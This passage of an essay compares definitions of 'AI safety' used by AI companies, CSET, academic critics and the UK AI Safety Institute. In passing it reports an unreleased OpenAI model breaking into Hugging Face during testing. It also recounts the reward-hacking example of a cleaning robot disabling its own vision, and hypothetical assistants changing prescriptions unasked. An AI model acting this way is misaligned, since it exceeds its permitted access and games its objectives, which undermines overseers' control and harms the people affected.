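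The threshold is useful only if the company judges the model correctly. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model because, Constantin reports, it had underestimated the model's capabilities. OpenAI also concluded that the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. In late September it was still working on a framework for safety cases, the term OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* uses for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk.

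Outside critics have found the frameworks hard to audit in other ways. One critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the standard for safeguards at the High level "super vague" because OpenAI did not specify how much assurance would be enough. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the latest version an improvement but says it still depends on the company's internal judgement. Google DeepMind itself expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis". In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds, but admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked.

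Still, specific rules make specific failures easier to find. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that some of the tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The 2026 policy made larger changes, separating Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The argument is reasonable, but it means an auditor can hold a company only to the current text, which the company can rewrite.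 California now requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework, but they still write it themselves.

### Why the companies chose these scopes

IBM favors a broad definition of AI safety partly because of its customers, which include governments, banks, telecommunications companies and healthcare providers. It argues that AI's performance depends on how people develop, train, tune and use it, and that a "holistic" approach helps the company better understand the potential risks. Its explainer adds that safe AI helps businesses avoid legal liability and poor decisions. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants, for example, is much more likely to discriminate against them than to help someone build a biological weapon.

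OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get proportionate attention. Anthropic likewise wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. A narrow scope also makes drastic remedies easier to justify. A company could reasonably halt development over a model that might help to cause a pandemic, but it could never release a model if it halted development over every biased answer.

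The frontier developers leave smaller harms to other policies. If the dosing assistant killed one patient, the harm would fall far below OpenAI's threshold and outside the catastrophic risks in Anthropic's policy. For such risks, Google DeepMind refers to Google's wider responsibility practices, and OpenAI refers to its other safety measures. Anthropic relies partly on its research into AI's effects on society and partly on its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) clarified the requirements for high-risk uses in health and finance, and added controls for cases where its Claude models take physical actions on their own. These rules mainly restrict what customers do. A hospital that broke them could be at fault for a wrong dose, but the update would not require Anthropic to hold back a model that calculated doses badly.

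## CSET: safety as research on unintended behaviour

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) treats a model that miscalculates doses as a standard safety problem, even if it harms only one patient. CSET is a policy research organisation in Georgetown University's school of foreign service. According to its *2023 Annual Report* (2023), CSET gives decision-makers analysis of the security implications of new technologies.

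In 2021 CSET began a series of briefs introducing AI safety to policymakers. In the first, CSET defined AI safety as an area of machine learning research that looks for "causes of unintended behavior in machine learning systems" and develops tools "to ensure these systems work safely and reliably". Machine learning is the branch of AI in which computers learn patterns from data.

CSET's definition, like the Toronto one, describes a field rather than a property of a system. It excludes older kinds of software. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a CSET brief on how AI might fail, cites the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of the harm competitive pressure can do. Two of the planes crashed, killing hundreds of people, but the aircraft doesn't use machine learning, so research on its faults would not be AI safety research in CSET's sense.

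The definition has no severity threshold and, read literally, doesn't require any harm. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) describes a 2014 experiment in which an image classifier confidently labelled a white dog an ostrich after researchers changed the photograph too slightly for people to notice. The mistake hurt nobody, but it was unintended, and the paper reporting the experiment became one of the most cited in the field.

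### Robustness, specification and assurance

CSET sorts safety problems into three groups, a scheme it took from researchers at DeepMind. Arnold and Toner illustrate each group with invented accidents.

A robust system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar conditions. In one scenario, engineers program driverless taxis to brake when a human face appears close to the windshield. The feature works when they test it by stepping in front of moving taxis. Then city buses start carrying ads for a Bruce Springsteen tour. The taxis mistake the printed face for a pedestrian and stop short near buses, causing thousands of collisions. Robustness also covers deliberate interference. In a real study, researchers got vision systems to ignore stop signs by putting a few small stickers on the signs.

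Specification means telling a system what its designers want. In Arnold and Toner's example, managers at a chip factory instruct their software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. The software overheats the factory's six lithography machines, which cost over $100 million each. With no chips to package, the line never starts, so it cannot have an unplanned outage. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* compares such failures to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for.

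Assurance means that people can understand, monitor and control a system while it is running. In another scenario, New York's hospitals use software to distribute ambulances. On New Year's Day, the software starts sending them to only a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but do nothing, because the software's strange decisions have always turned out well, and patients die in the resulting traffic jams.

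### What the definition leaves out

CSET's overview explicitly leaves out how to fit AI into existing networks and how to train the people who operate it, though it considers both "worthy of substantial attention". This boundary is awkward in the ambulance scenario, where engineers might have prevented the deaths with software that could explain its routing, or the city might have done so by training dispatchers to overrule it. Only the engineers' work would clearly be AI safety research under the 2021 definition, although Arnold and Toner list untrained and distracted users among the main risk factors for AI accidents.

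The word "unintended" also excludes deliberate misuse. Arnold and Toner separate accidents from intentional misuse, such as authoritarian governments using algorithms to discriminate by race or ideology. If a government's software is built to pick out members of a minority, it has no unintended behaviour to study when it does so. Yet Arnold and Toner count *unexpected* racial and gender discrimination as an AI accident. CSET's definition therefore covers a wider range of harms than NIST's "safe", which leaves out most discrimination, but it covers a biased hiring tool only if the developer did not intend the bias.

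The dosing assistant shows unintended behaviour if it misreads a weight or changes prescriptions without permission. If an outsider tampers with the assistant's data, Habli would call the result a security event, but Toner and Acharya include defences against such tampering in robustness research. The nurse's request for an untraceable lethal dose is harder to classify because the nurse intends the harm. But the hospital never intended its assistant to help with a murder, so a researcher could reasonably treat the assistant's answer as a specification failure.

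### The agenda of 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), published five years before CSET's series, Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley built a research agenda around unintended behaviour. They defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from poor design, and noted that people often called the effort to reduce them "AI safety". Much of the public discussion at the time concerned superintelligent machines, but they thought such scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation and preferred problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once.

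They described five, using an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a negative side effect).
- It earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision (reward hacking).
- It can't ask people about every object it finds, so it has to learn from occasional answers to throw away sweet wrappers and keep phones (scalable oversight).
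- While trying out mopping techniques, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration).
- It applies habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

Each problem called for a technical solution, and the obvious ones tended to fail. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer could subtract a penalty from the robot's reward based on *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), the distance between the room's present state, *s*ᵢ, and its initial state, *s*₀. The robot would then avoid breaking vases, but it would also resist changes that people made. If someone moved a chair, the robot would have a reason to move it back. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That solves the chair problem, but it relies on inaction being harmless, and a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box might drop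 it.

Amodei and colleagues strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but did not cover those subjects. CSET's scheme covers similar problems, with side effects and reward hacking under specification, and exploration and distributional shift under robustness. CSET gives more prominence to understanding how a model works internally, which none of the five problems is about. It also includes deliberate attacks under robustness. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases to look for aspects that such technical frameworks do not adequately address.

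### Counting the field in 2022

Measuring how much AI safety research exists requires deciding what counts. Toner and Acharya, who call AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all", searched CSET's Map of Science for work on robustness, interpretability (understanding how models work inside) and reward learning, in which a system learns its goal from people. The map groups papers into clusters based on which ones cite each other.

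CSET's researchers first listed search terms such as "adversarial example" and "reward learning". They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers used one of the terms and at least half were about AI. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each, they kept 13. Finally, they read a random sample of titles and abstracts from these and dropped every cluster in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant.

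The remaining eight clusters contained 15,197 papers. Clusters made up mostly of AI papers contained over 1.9 million papers in total, so safety's share was about 0.8%. Toner and Acharya put it at "less than 1 percent". Some of the papers counted had nothing to do with safety, and weighting each cluster by its estimated share of relevant papers leaves roughly 12,500, or 0.7%.

Several judgement calls affected the total. Toner and Acharya included research in which robots learn by imitating people, but called this "a borderline decision". Excluding the cluster that consists mostly of such work would reduce the total by 15%. They left "distributional shift" out of the search terms because researchers use the phrase throughout machine learning, although it was one of the five problems in the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That paper is also missing from the total. It belongs to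 a ninth cluster, on AI risks and the future of AI, which they describe in an appendix but did not count because most of it is not technical research.

### CSET's wider definition

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes data on research trends, later measured the field again using a broader definition. *How we define AI safety tools*, which CSET analysts helped write, describes safety research as work that aims to make AI systems do their intended jobs well in real-world conditions, "with minimal adverse side effects".

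The new definition includes much of what the 2021 overview set aside, such as research on training users, on how people interact with AI, and on governance measures that affect how a system performs. ETO also lists undesired bias explicitly. The definition still excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning and usually excludes public policy research. It also excludes research on indirect effects, such as how AI might eventually destabilise some governments.

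ETO also had to decide whose intentions matter, since developers often don't state them. It assumes that nobody intends a system to do something a reasonable third party would condemn, unless there is evidence otherwise. A study of a credit-scoring model that illegally discriminates by race would normally count as safety research. If emails showed that the lender wanted the model to discriminate, the discrimination would be intended, and the same study might not count. This matters little when counting papers, but it would be a serious flaw in a law, because it would exempt lenders who discriminate on purpose.

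CSET has also used the label "AI safety" more loosely for its own publications. By late 2023 it was listing a report on AI standards and its commentary on the White House's voluntary commitments from seven AI companies alongside its technical briefs on safety. This work for policymakers goes well beyond the machine learning research described in the 2021 definition, which CSET had not withdrawn.

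To apply the new definition to a huge database, ETO had CSET staff label a sample of articles by hand. It then wrote simple, mostly keyword-based rules to predict the labels, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time when they marked an article as safety research. ETO used the rules to train a classifier and ran it on every English-language AI article in the database. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, but the share is still about 2% because the rest of AI research grew too. ETO's latest table, *AI safety*, attributes 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 to American organisations, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide.

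### Why the shares are not comparable

The 3% figure that IBM quotes from the Center for AI Safety's 2023 Impact Report seems to be another measurement of the same thing, but IBM does not give the definition or method behind it.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 count, is easier to check because its code and data are public. It used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted since 2019. It counted papers on frontier AI safety and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and classified papers on fairness and reliability separately.

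| Count | What counts as safety | What it is a share of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Robustness, interpretability and reward learning | Papers in clusters with a majority of AI papers | Under 1% |
| ETO, 2018–2023 | Performing intended functions with minimal side effects, including bias | English-language AI articles | About 2% |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | IBM does not specify | "Technical research" | 3% |
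| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, 2019–2026 | Frontier safety and misalignment | Papers at three conferences | 4.2% |

The narrow definition in the last row gives twice the share of ETO's broad one, but the two counts cover different publications and different years. ETO includes AI articles from far beyond the top conferences. At the three conferences, safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026, so the later years pull up the average. This rise is more informative than any comparison between rows because the yearly figures all come from one method.

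The Center for AI Safety's priorities may help explain its 3% figure. The Center's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* describes a mission centred on large-scale dangers, and its *AI Safety Research* says it avoids projects that make a model safer only by making it more capable. If the Center had counted papers by those standards, it would have left out much of what ETO includes. But it could have used a broader rule for its statistics than for choosing its own projects.

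Whether a paper counts as AI safety research depends on the definition used. Arnold and Toner imagine a phone app that misses skin cancers in Black users because its developers trained it mainly on data from northern Europe. ETO would count a paper on fixing that app, because it deals with undesired bias. In the 2026 conference count, the paper would probably fall under fairness or reliability. *RAFT* (2021), a test of how well AI can classify texts, includes an even stricter rule, under which a paper counts only if it was motivated by concern about AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, so the skin-cancer paper would not qualify. It could qualify in *AI safety* (2020), a count whose search terms covered fairness, privacy and policy, if it mentioned both "ethics" and "bias".

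The sharpest disagreement is over reliability, which is part of CSET's 2021 definition. *Whose Safety?* (2026) puts it in a separate class so that general improvements in reliability do not count as safety. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that some people in the field have criticised the spread of the term "AI safety" from existential risks to subjects such as bias, while others have welcomed it.

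These choices would matter if a government set a target for safety research. Arnold and Toner urged the United States to invest more in it, arguing that almost none of the billions spent on AI research went to safety. If Congress required 5% of federal AI research money to go to safety, an agency that already funded work on biased algorithms could move closer to the target by adopting ETO's definition, without funding any new projects.

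## Scholars' dispute over a broad or narrow definition

Philosophers and engineers have argued about what "AI safety" should cover. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?*, make the fullest case for a broad definition. Others want a narrower one, and some would rather drop the phrase.

### The Safety Conception

Harding and Kirk-Giannini call their definition the Safety Conception. Under it, a research project belongs to the field "just in case it is aimed at preventing or reducing harms" that come from developing and deploying AI. Philosophers use "just in case" to mean "if and only if", so the field includes every project with that aim and no others.

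The definition sets no minimum severity and doesn't limit which harms or causes count. Research to make the hospital's dosing assistant less dangerous would be AI safety research whether it dealt with misread weights, tampered data, a nurse who wants a lethal dose, or an assistant that changes prescriptions by itself. Research on preventing biased hiring, leaks of private data or human extinction would also count.

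Some research on AI and ethics still falls outside this definition. A study of what the hospital owes patients whom the assistant has already hurt is mainly about justice. A study of whether a government may let software decide benefit claims is about legitimate power, and a project to improve political representation with AI aims at a benefit. Excluding projects of this last kind leaves out the half of IBM's definition that concerns benefiting humanity. Whether work counts as AI safety research also depends on the researchers' aims. A mathematician who proves a theorem about neural networks out of curiosity isn't doing AI safety research, even if engineers later use the theorem to prevent accidents.

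### Two habits that conflict with it

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked. But they distinguish a group's *manifest* concept, which its members believe they are applying, from its *operative* concept, which actually guides what they include. They find two habits that don't fit the Safety Conception.

One view, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the Catastrophic Conception, is that AI safety is wholly or mainly about catastrophes caused by future systems. A 2021 research agenda from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, for example, emphasises "long-term and long-tail risks", where "long-tail" roughly means catastrophic. CSET defines safety as research on unintended behaviour, without that emphasis, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite its definition as close to their own.

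The other habit is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards, estimates how likely they are and manages the risk. Its methods suit a test of whether a vision system works in fog, but not a philosophical argument about whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power, or a proposal to license models based on how much computation was used to train them. If engineering methods define the field, such work falls outside it even when it aims to prevent harm.

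### The argument for a broad concept

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering, a method of assessing and improving a concept instead of only describing how people use it. They first decide what a concept of AI safety should do, which is to explain why the field's central projects belong together and to help reduce harm from AI.

On the first purpose, they point out that research on interpretability or hostile inputs applies to present systems as much as to future ones. Harms also share causes. Language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of the text they learned from, so a field restricted to catastrophes would study only some of the effects of that text.

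For the second purpose, they imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm they are expected to prevent. The second does the same but considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering. The second and third will pass over some projects and experts that could have prevented harm. Another problem with considering only future catastrophes is that framing can determine what counts as "safety". If two teams ran the same experiment on a present-day model, it would count only for the team that claimed its results would carry over to future systems.

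One worry is that a broad field would neglect extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would no longer come first automatically, but would still do so if it had the most merit, which they suspect it does not.

That reply works only if someone can rank the projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one project is certain to prevent 100 deaths and another has a small chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people. The second prevents more deaths on average if its chance of success is above 1 in 100,000, since 10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100. Nobody can measure a chance that small, so people who disagreed about the definition would go on to disagree about the estimate.

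Harding and Kirk-Giannini also stipulate that their first community ranks projects on merit, but adopting a definition doesn't make real funders do that. Funders might come to favour projects that show results soonest. Reserving a budget for catastrophic risks could be a sensible precaution, even though it departs from ranking all projects together.

### From the best concept to the best policy

Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that policymakers as well as researchers should use the Safety Conception. They make three modest practical proposals: researchers on social and catastrophic harms should publish in the same venues, AI companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and political discussions of AI safety should include experts on both kinds of harm. The last proposal follows fairly well from their argument, since a committee that hears only from specialists in one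 kind of harm will probably miss others.

It doesn't follow that a statute should define safety this way. Conceptual engineering starts from a concept's purpose, and a statute has purposes that Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't consider. People need to know from it in advance what they must do, and a court needs to be able to decide whether they did it. If a law required companies to "reduce harms from AI", a hospital couldn't tell whether a rude chatbot had broken it. The Safety Conception also classifies research projects by their aims, while a regulator has to classify products, companies and incidents. A legislature could consistently consult experts on every kind of harm and then pass a law that covers only pandemics.

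Critics of narrow definitions are right to worry that a developer could talk at length about distant catastrophes while resisting rules for the products it sells now. But a government can deal with that by passing more than one law, without covering every harm in one definition.

### What published safety research covers

Published safety research is not nearly all about extinction, according to *AI Safety for Everyone*, a literature review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025). If it were, the Safety Conception would look strange. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and 117 more by following citations from 11 influential works. They then dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, did not state a need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow use,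 which left 383.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that learns from mislabelled pictures. The second largest covered a lack of monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its decisions, and the third covered systems whose designers had misunderstood the requirements. The smallest group, on "undesirable behavior", contained the papers that directly discussed existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh still consider existential risk important, but they conclude that AI safety continues older work on the safety of technology and that researchers who doubt the predictions of extinction belong in the field.

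The review is better evidence of how broad the field is than of how much research each topic receives. Searching for "robust" brings in papers on noisy data. The search also ended on 1 November 2023 and missed most preprints and all the discussion on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. People concerned about catastrophe publish much of their work on those two websites, so the share of research on existential risk is probably higher than in the review.

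### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli trace how the meaning of "safe" has changed rather than defend a definition. They use an idea from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who in 2016 described how concepts related to harm tend to widen. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by a child against someone weaker. People later applied the word to milder acts, such as unintentional or one-off ones (vertical creep), and to new settings, such as offices and the internet (horizontal creep).

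Fearnley and Habli start from the engineering definition and count the addition of systemic injustice as horizontal creep. Examples of such injustice include hiring software that disadvantages women and fake news that weakens trust in elections. In 2023, for instance, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, asked for an "expansive" definition that ran from car crashes to poor working conditions in the AI supply chain. Fearnley and Habli also count existential risk as horizontal creep. Their main example of vertical creep is mental health. Engineers had considered severe conditions such as trauma, but some AI researchers now include anxiety caused by a manipulative chatbot, or low mood after hours on an addictive social media feed.

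This widening would prompt a hospital that thinks only of overdoses to also check whether its dosing assistant gives one ethnic group too little pain relief, which it may not otherwise notice. Fearnley and Habli also expect better safety cases, because developers can no longer assume that everyone knows which harms "safe" covers and must name them.

The drawbacks of a broad definition include quarrels within the field and a loss of meaning. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". A vague concept also makes it easier for companies to engage in "safetywashing", or presenting general improvements in their models as progress on safety. Fearnley and Habli warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word becomes "operationally meaningless". But they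 also think a strict engineering definition would miss real harms, so they ask people to state which meaning they are using.

Whether the definition of AI safety has broadened depends on where the history starts. Technology editor Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, reports that for most of the previous decade a small group used the phrase for catastrophic risks, which makes algorithmic bias a later addition. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told him that safety work had always been broad and that some people were now trying to narrow it. Fearnley and Habli start from safety in engineering, which makes both bias and existential risk later additions. Calling existential risk an addition is debatable, since extinction is plainly a harm to human life, but they answer that existential risk also includes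 people surviving and losing control over their future.

The engineering baseline does not settle every case either. *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the 2025 proceedings of a meeting on open AI, raises the question of whether air pollution is a matter of car safety. Exhaust fumes damage health and the environment, which are both on the engineers' list of harms, but a buyer who asks whether a car is safe is usually thinking about crashes. The proceedings conclude that developers need outside stakeholders to help decide what safety covers in each use.

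### Separate names for separate problems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti that the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" needs a different name from the work of making banks' AI lend fairly. He reasoned that different problems usually call for different thinking. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which also works on existential risk, similarly advised people worried about deepfakes to say "deepfakes".

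Harding and Kirk-Giannini would reject even a friendly separation, because they think the two kinds of harm have too much in common to justify a separate discipline devoted only to extinction, whatever its name. How much they have in common is partly an empirical question. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences with those of 1,780 safety papers. Both sets of papers covered interpretability, misleading benchmarks and weak governance. But almost only the ethics papers covered people's ability to contest automated decisions, and almost only the safety papers covered AI that improves itself. This suggests that the two groups of researchers could share many tools, and that Yudkowsky is still right about some of the problems.

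Safety and ethics researchers already work largely apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords to classify 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two communities. However, 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both, so the division is less complete than the collaboration figures suggest.

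Some of the dispute is about resources. Yudkowsky suspects that researchers on bias want to broaden the term to stop efforts to prevent human extinction. Roytburg and Miller describe the opposite complaint, that speculation about extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Both complaints help explain why people care so much about the label, though neither is evidence that one definition is better.

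Albergotti's own objection is that no single agency could handle every problem a broad definition covers. He asks readers to imagine the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm, also handling discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. This is a strong argument against giving one agency every AI problem, but a much weaker one against a broad research field, since a field can supply experts to several agencies. He also fears that if safety includes the ethnic mix of AI-generated pictures, political fights over the pictures will damage work on bioweapon risks. This political prediction could be correct even if the Safety Conception is the better concept.

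### Dividing safety from security

A definition can also be narrow about causes but broad about harms. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as a system's ability to "avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", and AI security as its ability to remain "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". Bias and extinction can both be safety problems under this definition, but only if they are unintended.

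Lin and colleagues justify separating AI safety from AI security with an example from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation on what he receives, and if noise on the line has changed the message, his number will almost certainly differ from Alice's. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who changes the message deliberately and can calculate a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, which also depends on a secret key that Eve doesn't have. Accidents and attacks therefore require different tools, even when they damage the message in the same way. For AI, they similarly recommend testing and alignment for safety, and encryption and access controls for security.

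The nurse's request for a lethal dose is as hard to classify here as it is under IBM's distinction between safety and security. For chatbots, Lin and colleagues list avoiding harmful instructions under safety and preventing intentional misuse under security, so her request could belong to both. Many researchers don't separate safety from security. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) sorts participants' definitions of safety into three groups, one of which is safety with respect to adversaries. Those participants saw resilience as a key part of safety.

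Lin and colleagues accept that safety and security are intertwined, since a hacker who takes over a car can make it crash. Their distinction is a good reason to hire specialists in both, but writing it into law could leave a gap, because a duty limited to unintended harm would not cover a crash the hacker caused on purpose.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) distinguishes safety from security by who sets the standard. Safety depends on how much risk a society will tolerate, while security depends on a policy written by the system's owner. If a hospital forbids its AI assistant to prescribe opioids and the assistant always obeys, the hospital has enforced its policy, but patients may still face too much risk from other drugs the assistant prescribes. On this view, most of what AI companies call safety in their frontier frameworks is closer to security, because the companies set the boundaries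 themselves.

### The complaint from safety engineering

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", meaning that they take terms from defence and other safety-critical fields and change their meanings. They object most to treating safety as alignment, the effort to make a system pursue the goals people intend, because a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still be dangerous. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) makes the same complaint about "equating safety measures with a system meeting its intent". If a hospital asks for an assistant that minimises pain, for instance, the assistant could succeed by recommending addictive doses.

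The meaning of "red-teaming" has also changed. In cybersecurity, it means staging an attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond, but AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs. A traditional safety case uses evidence to argue that a system is acceptably safe for one specific use, measured against a limit set in advance. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise Google DeepMind for using safety cases to help set that limit.

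They contrast this with the levels that engineers use for protective equipment such as an emergency shutdown. At the lowest level, the equipment may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest, between 0.001% and 0.01%. A developer's claim that its model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" comes with no such number. They warn that a military official could see the words "safety case" and assume that the system has met military standards.

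Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against engineering definitions in general on the grounds that autonomous AI could cause harms with no precedent in traditional safety engineering. Khlaaf and Myers West regard many such fears as speculative. That view was easier to defend in April 2025 than it is after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing. Some developers, such as OpenAI with its safety cases, have moved closer to the vocabulary of traditional safety engineering.

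However, Khlaaf and Myers West's main political point doesn't depend on which methods engineers use. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, and the public and its representatives should decide how much to accept. AI companies that choose their own thresholds both measure the risk and decide how much is acceptable.

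### "Responsible AI" as a rival term

Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, would replace the term "AI safety" with "responsible AI". He proposed this in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (Ng, 2025), written the same week in February 2025 that the American vice president, J.D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Ng welcomed the change of emphasis. He compares AI to a laptop, which is neither safe nor unsafe until somebody uses it. He argues that "AI safety" wrongly places the danger in the technology, while "responsible AI" makes the people who build and use applications responsible for preventing harm. He still wants to eliminate harmful uses such as sexual deepfakes and unsafe medical diagnoses.

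The best objection to Ng's argument comes from his own example of an unsafe aeroplane, which is likely to crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot because of how the manufacturer built it. Some AI failures are similar. If a model invents drug doses, the fault is in the model, even though a careful doctor may catch some of the errors. The laptop comparison is weaker still for an AI agent that takes actions nobody asked for.

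His complaint also applies to only one version of safety. Engineers have long judged products in their intended use, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that language models should be judged the same way. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) distinguishes a *concept*, such as justice, from the various *conceptions* of it that people hold. Someone who dislikes the focus on science-fiction scenarios can reject that conception and propose a better one without giving up the concept of AI safety.

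"Responsible AI" is no more precise than "AI safety". Ng uses it as a replacement for "AI safety", while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use it to cover both safety and ethics. A legislator who switched terms would still have to specify which harms, causes and systems the law covers.

Some scholars defend imprecision. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) describes AI safety as a "boundary object", a loosely shared idea that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on a definition, and gives President Biden's broad 2023 executive order as an example. A loose definition may help people negotiate a declaration or form a coalition, but it works less well once someone has to comply. Wang also notes that a model could be safe under a bill about mass casualties and still fail the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which covers discrimination.

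## Safety or security: institutes in Britain and the United States, and China's framework

Governments usually define AI safety indirectly, by setting up an agency and telling it which risks to study, so readers have to infer the definition from the list. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and by the middle of 2025 both had removed "safety" from the name. In China's main text on the subject, the choice between "safety" and "security" did not arise, because Chinese has one word for both.

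### Britain's first remit

The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), says the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Surprise is an odd basis for a safety remit because it is a poor measure of harm. Another case of discrimination by hiring software would be unjust but unsurprising, since the problem is well known, while a model that learned to copy itself onto other computers would be surprising even before it hurt anyone.

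The list of planned tests was broader than that mission suggests. It had four parts:

- **Dual-use capabilities:** whether a model could help someone to commit cybercrime, acquire weapons or run a large disinformation campaign.
- **Societal impacts:** psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy.
- **System safety and security:** whether a model's safeguards hold up against people determined to break them.
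- **Loss of control:** whether a model can deceive its operators, replicate itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

Security was part of the remit from the beginning, and the paper states that "both AI safety and security are in scope". The remit covers ordinary malfunction less clearly. If a hospital's dosing assistant misreads a patient's weight, the error fits none of the four headings well, and the institute would have had no reason to examine the assistant unless it ran on one of the most advanced models.

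The institute was not a regulator, and the government did not want it to certify any system as "safe". Its remit therefore did not directly affect which products a company could sell.

According to Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, the prime minister's office and the technology department promised that the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gave a tool for checking training data for bias as an example of what the institute might build.

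But the same government used a narrower scope for the AI Safety Summit it hosted that November. In its introduction to the summit, it limited the discussion of "frontier AI safety" mainly to misuse and loss of control, and said that existing international processes were the best place to deal with misinformation, discrimination and mass automation. So "AI safety" had both a wide and a narrow official meaning in Britain more than a year before the institute changed its name.

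### The change of name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's announcement, says the new name reflects a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The announcement adds that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

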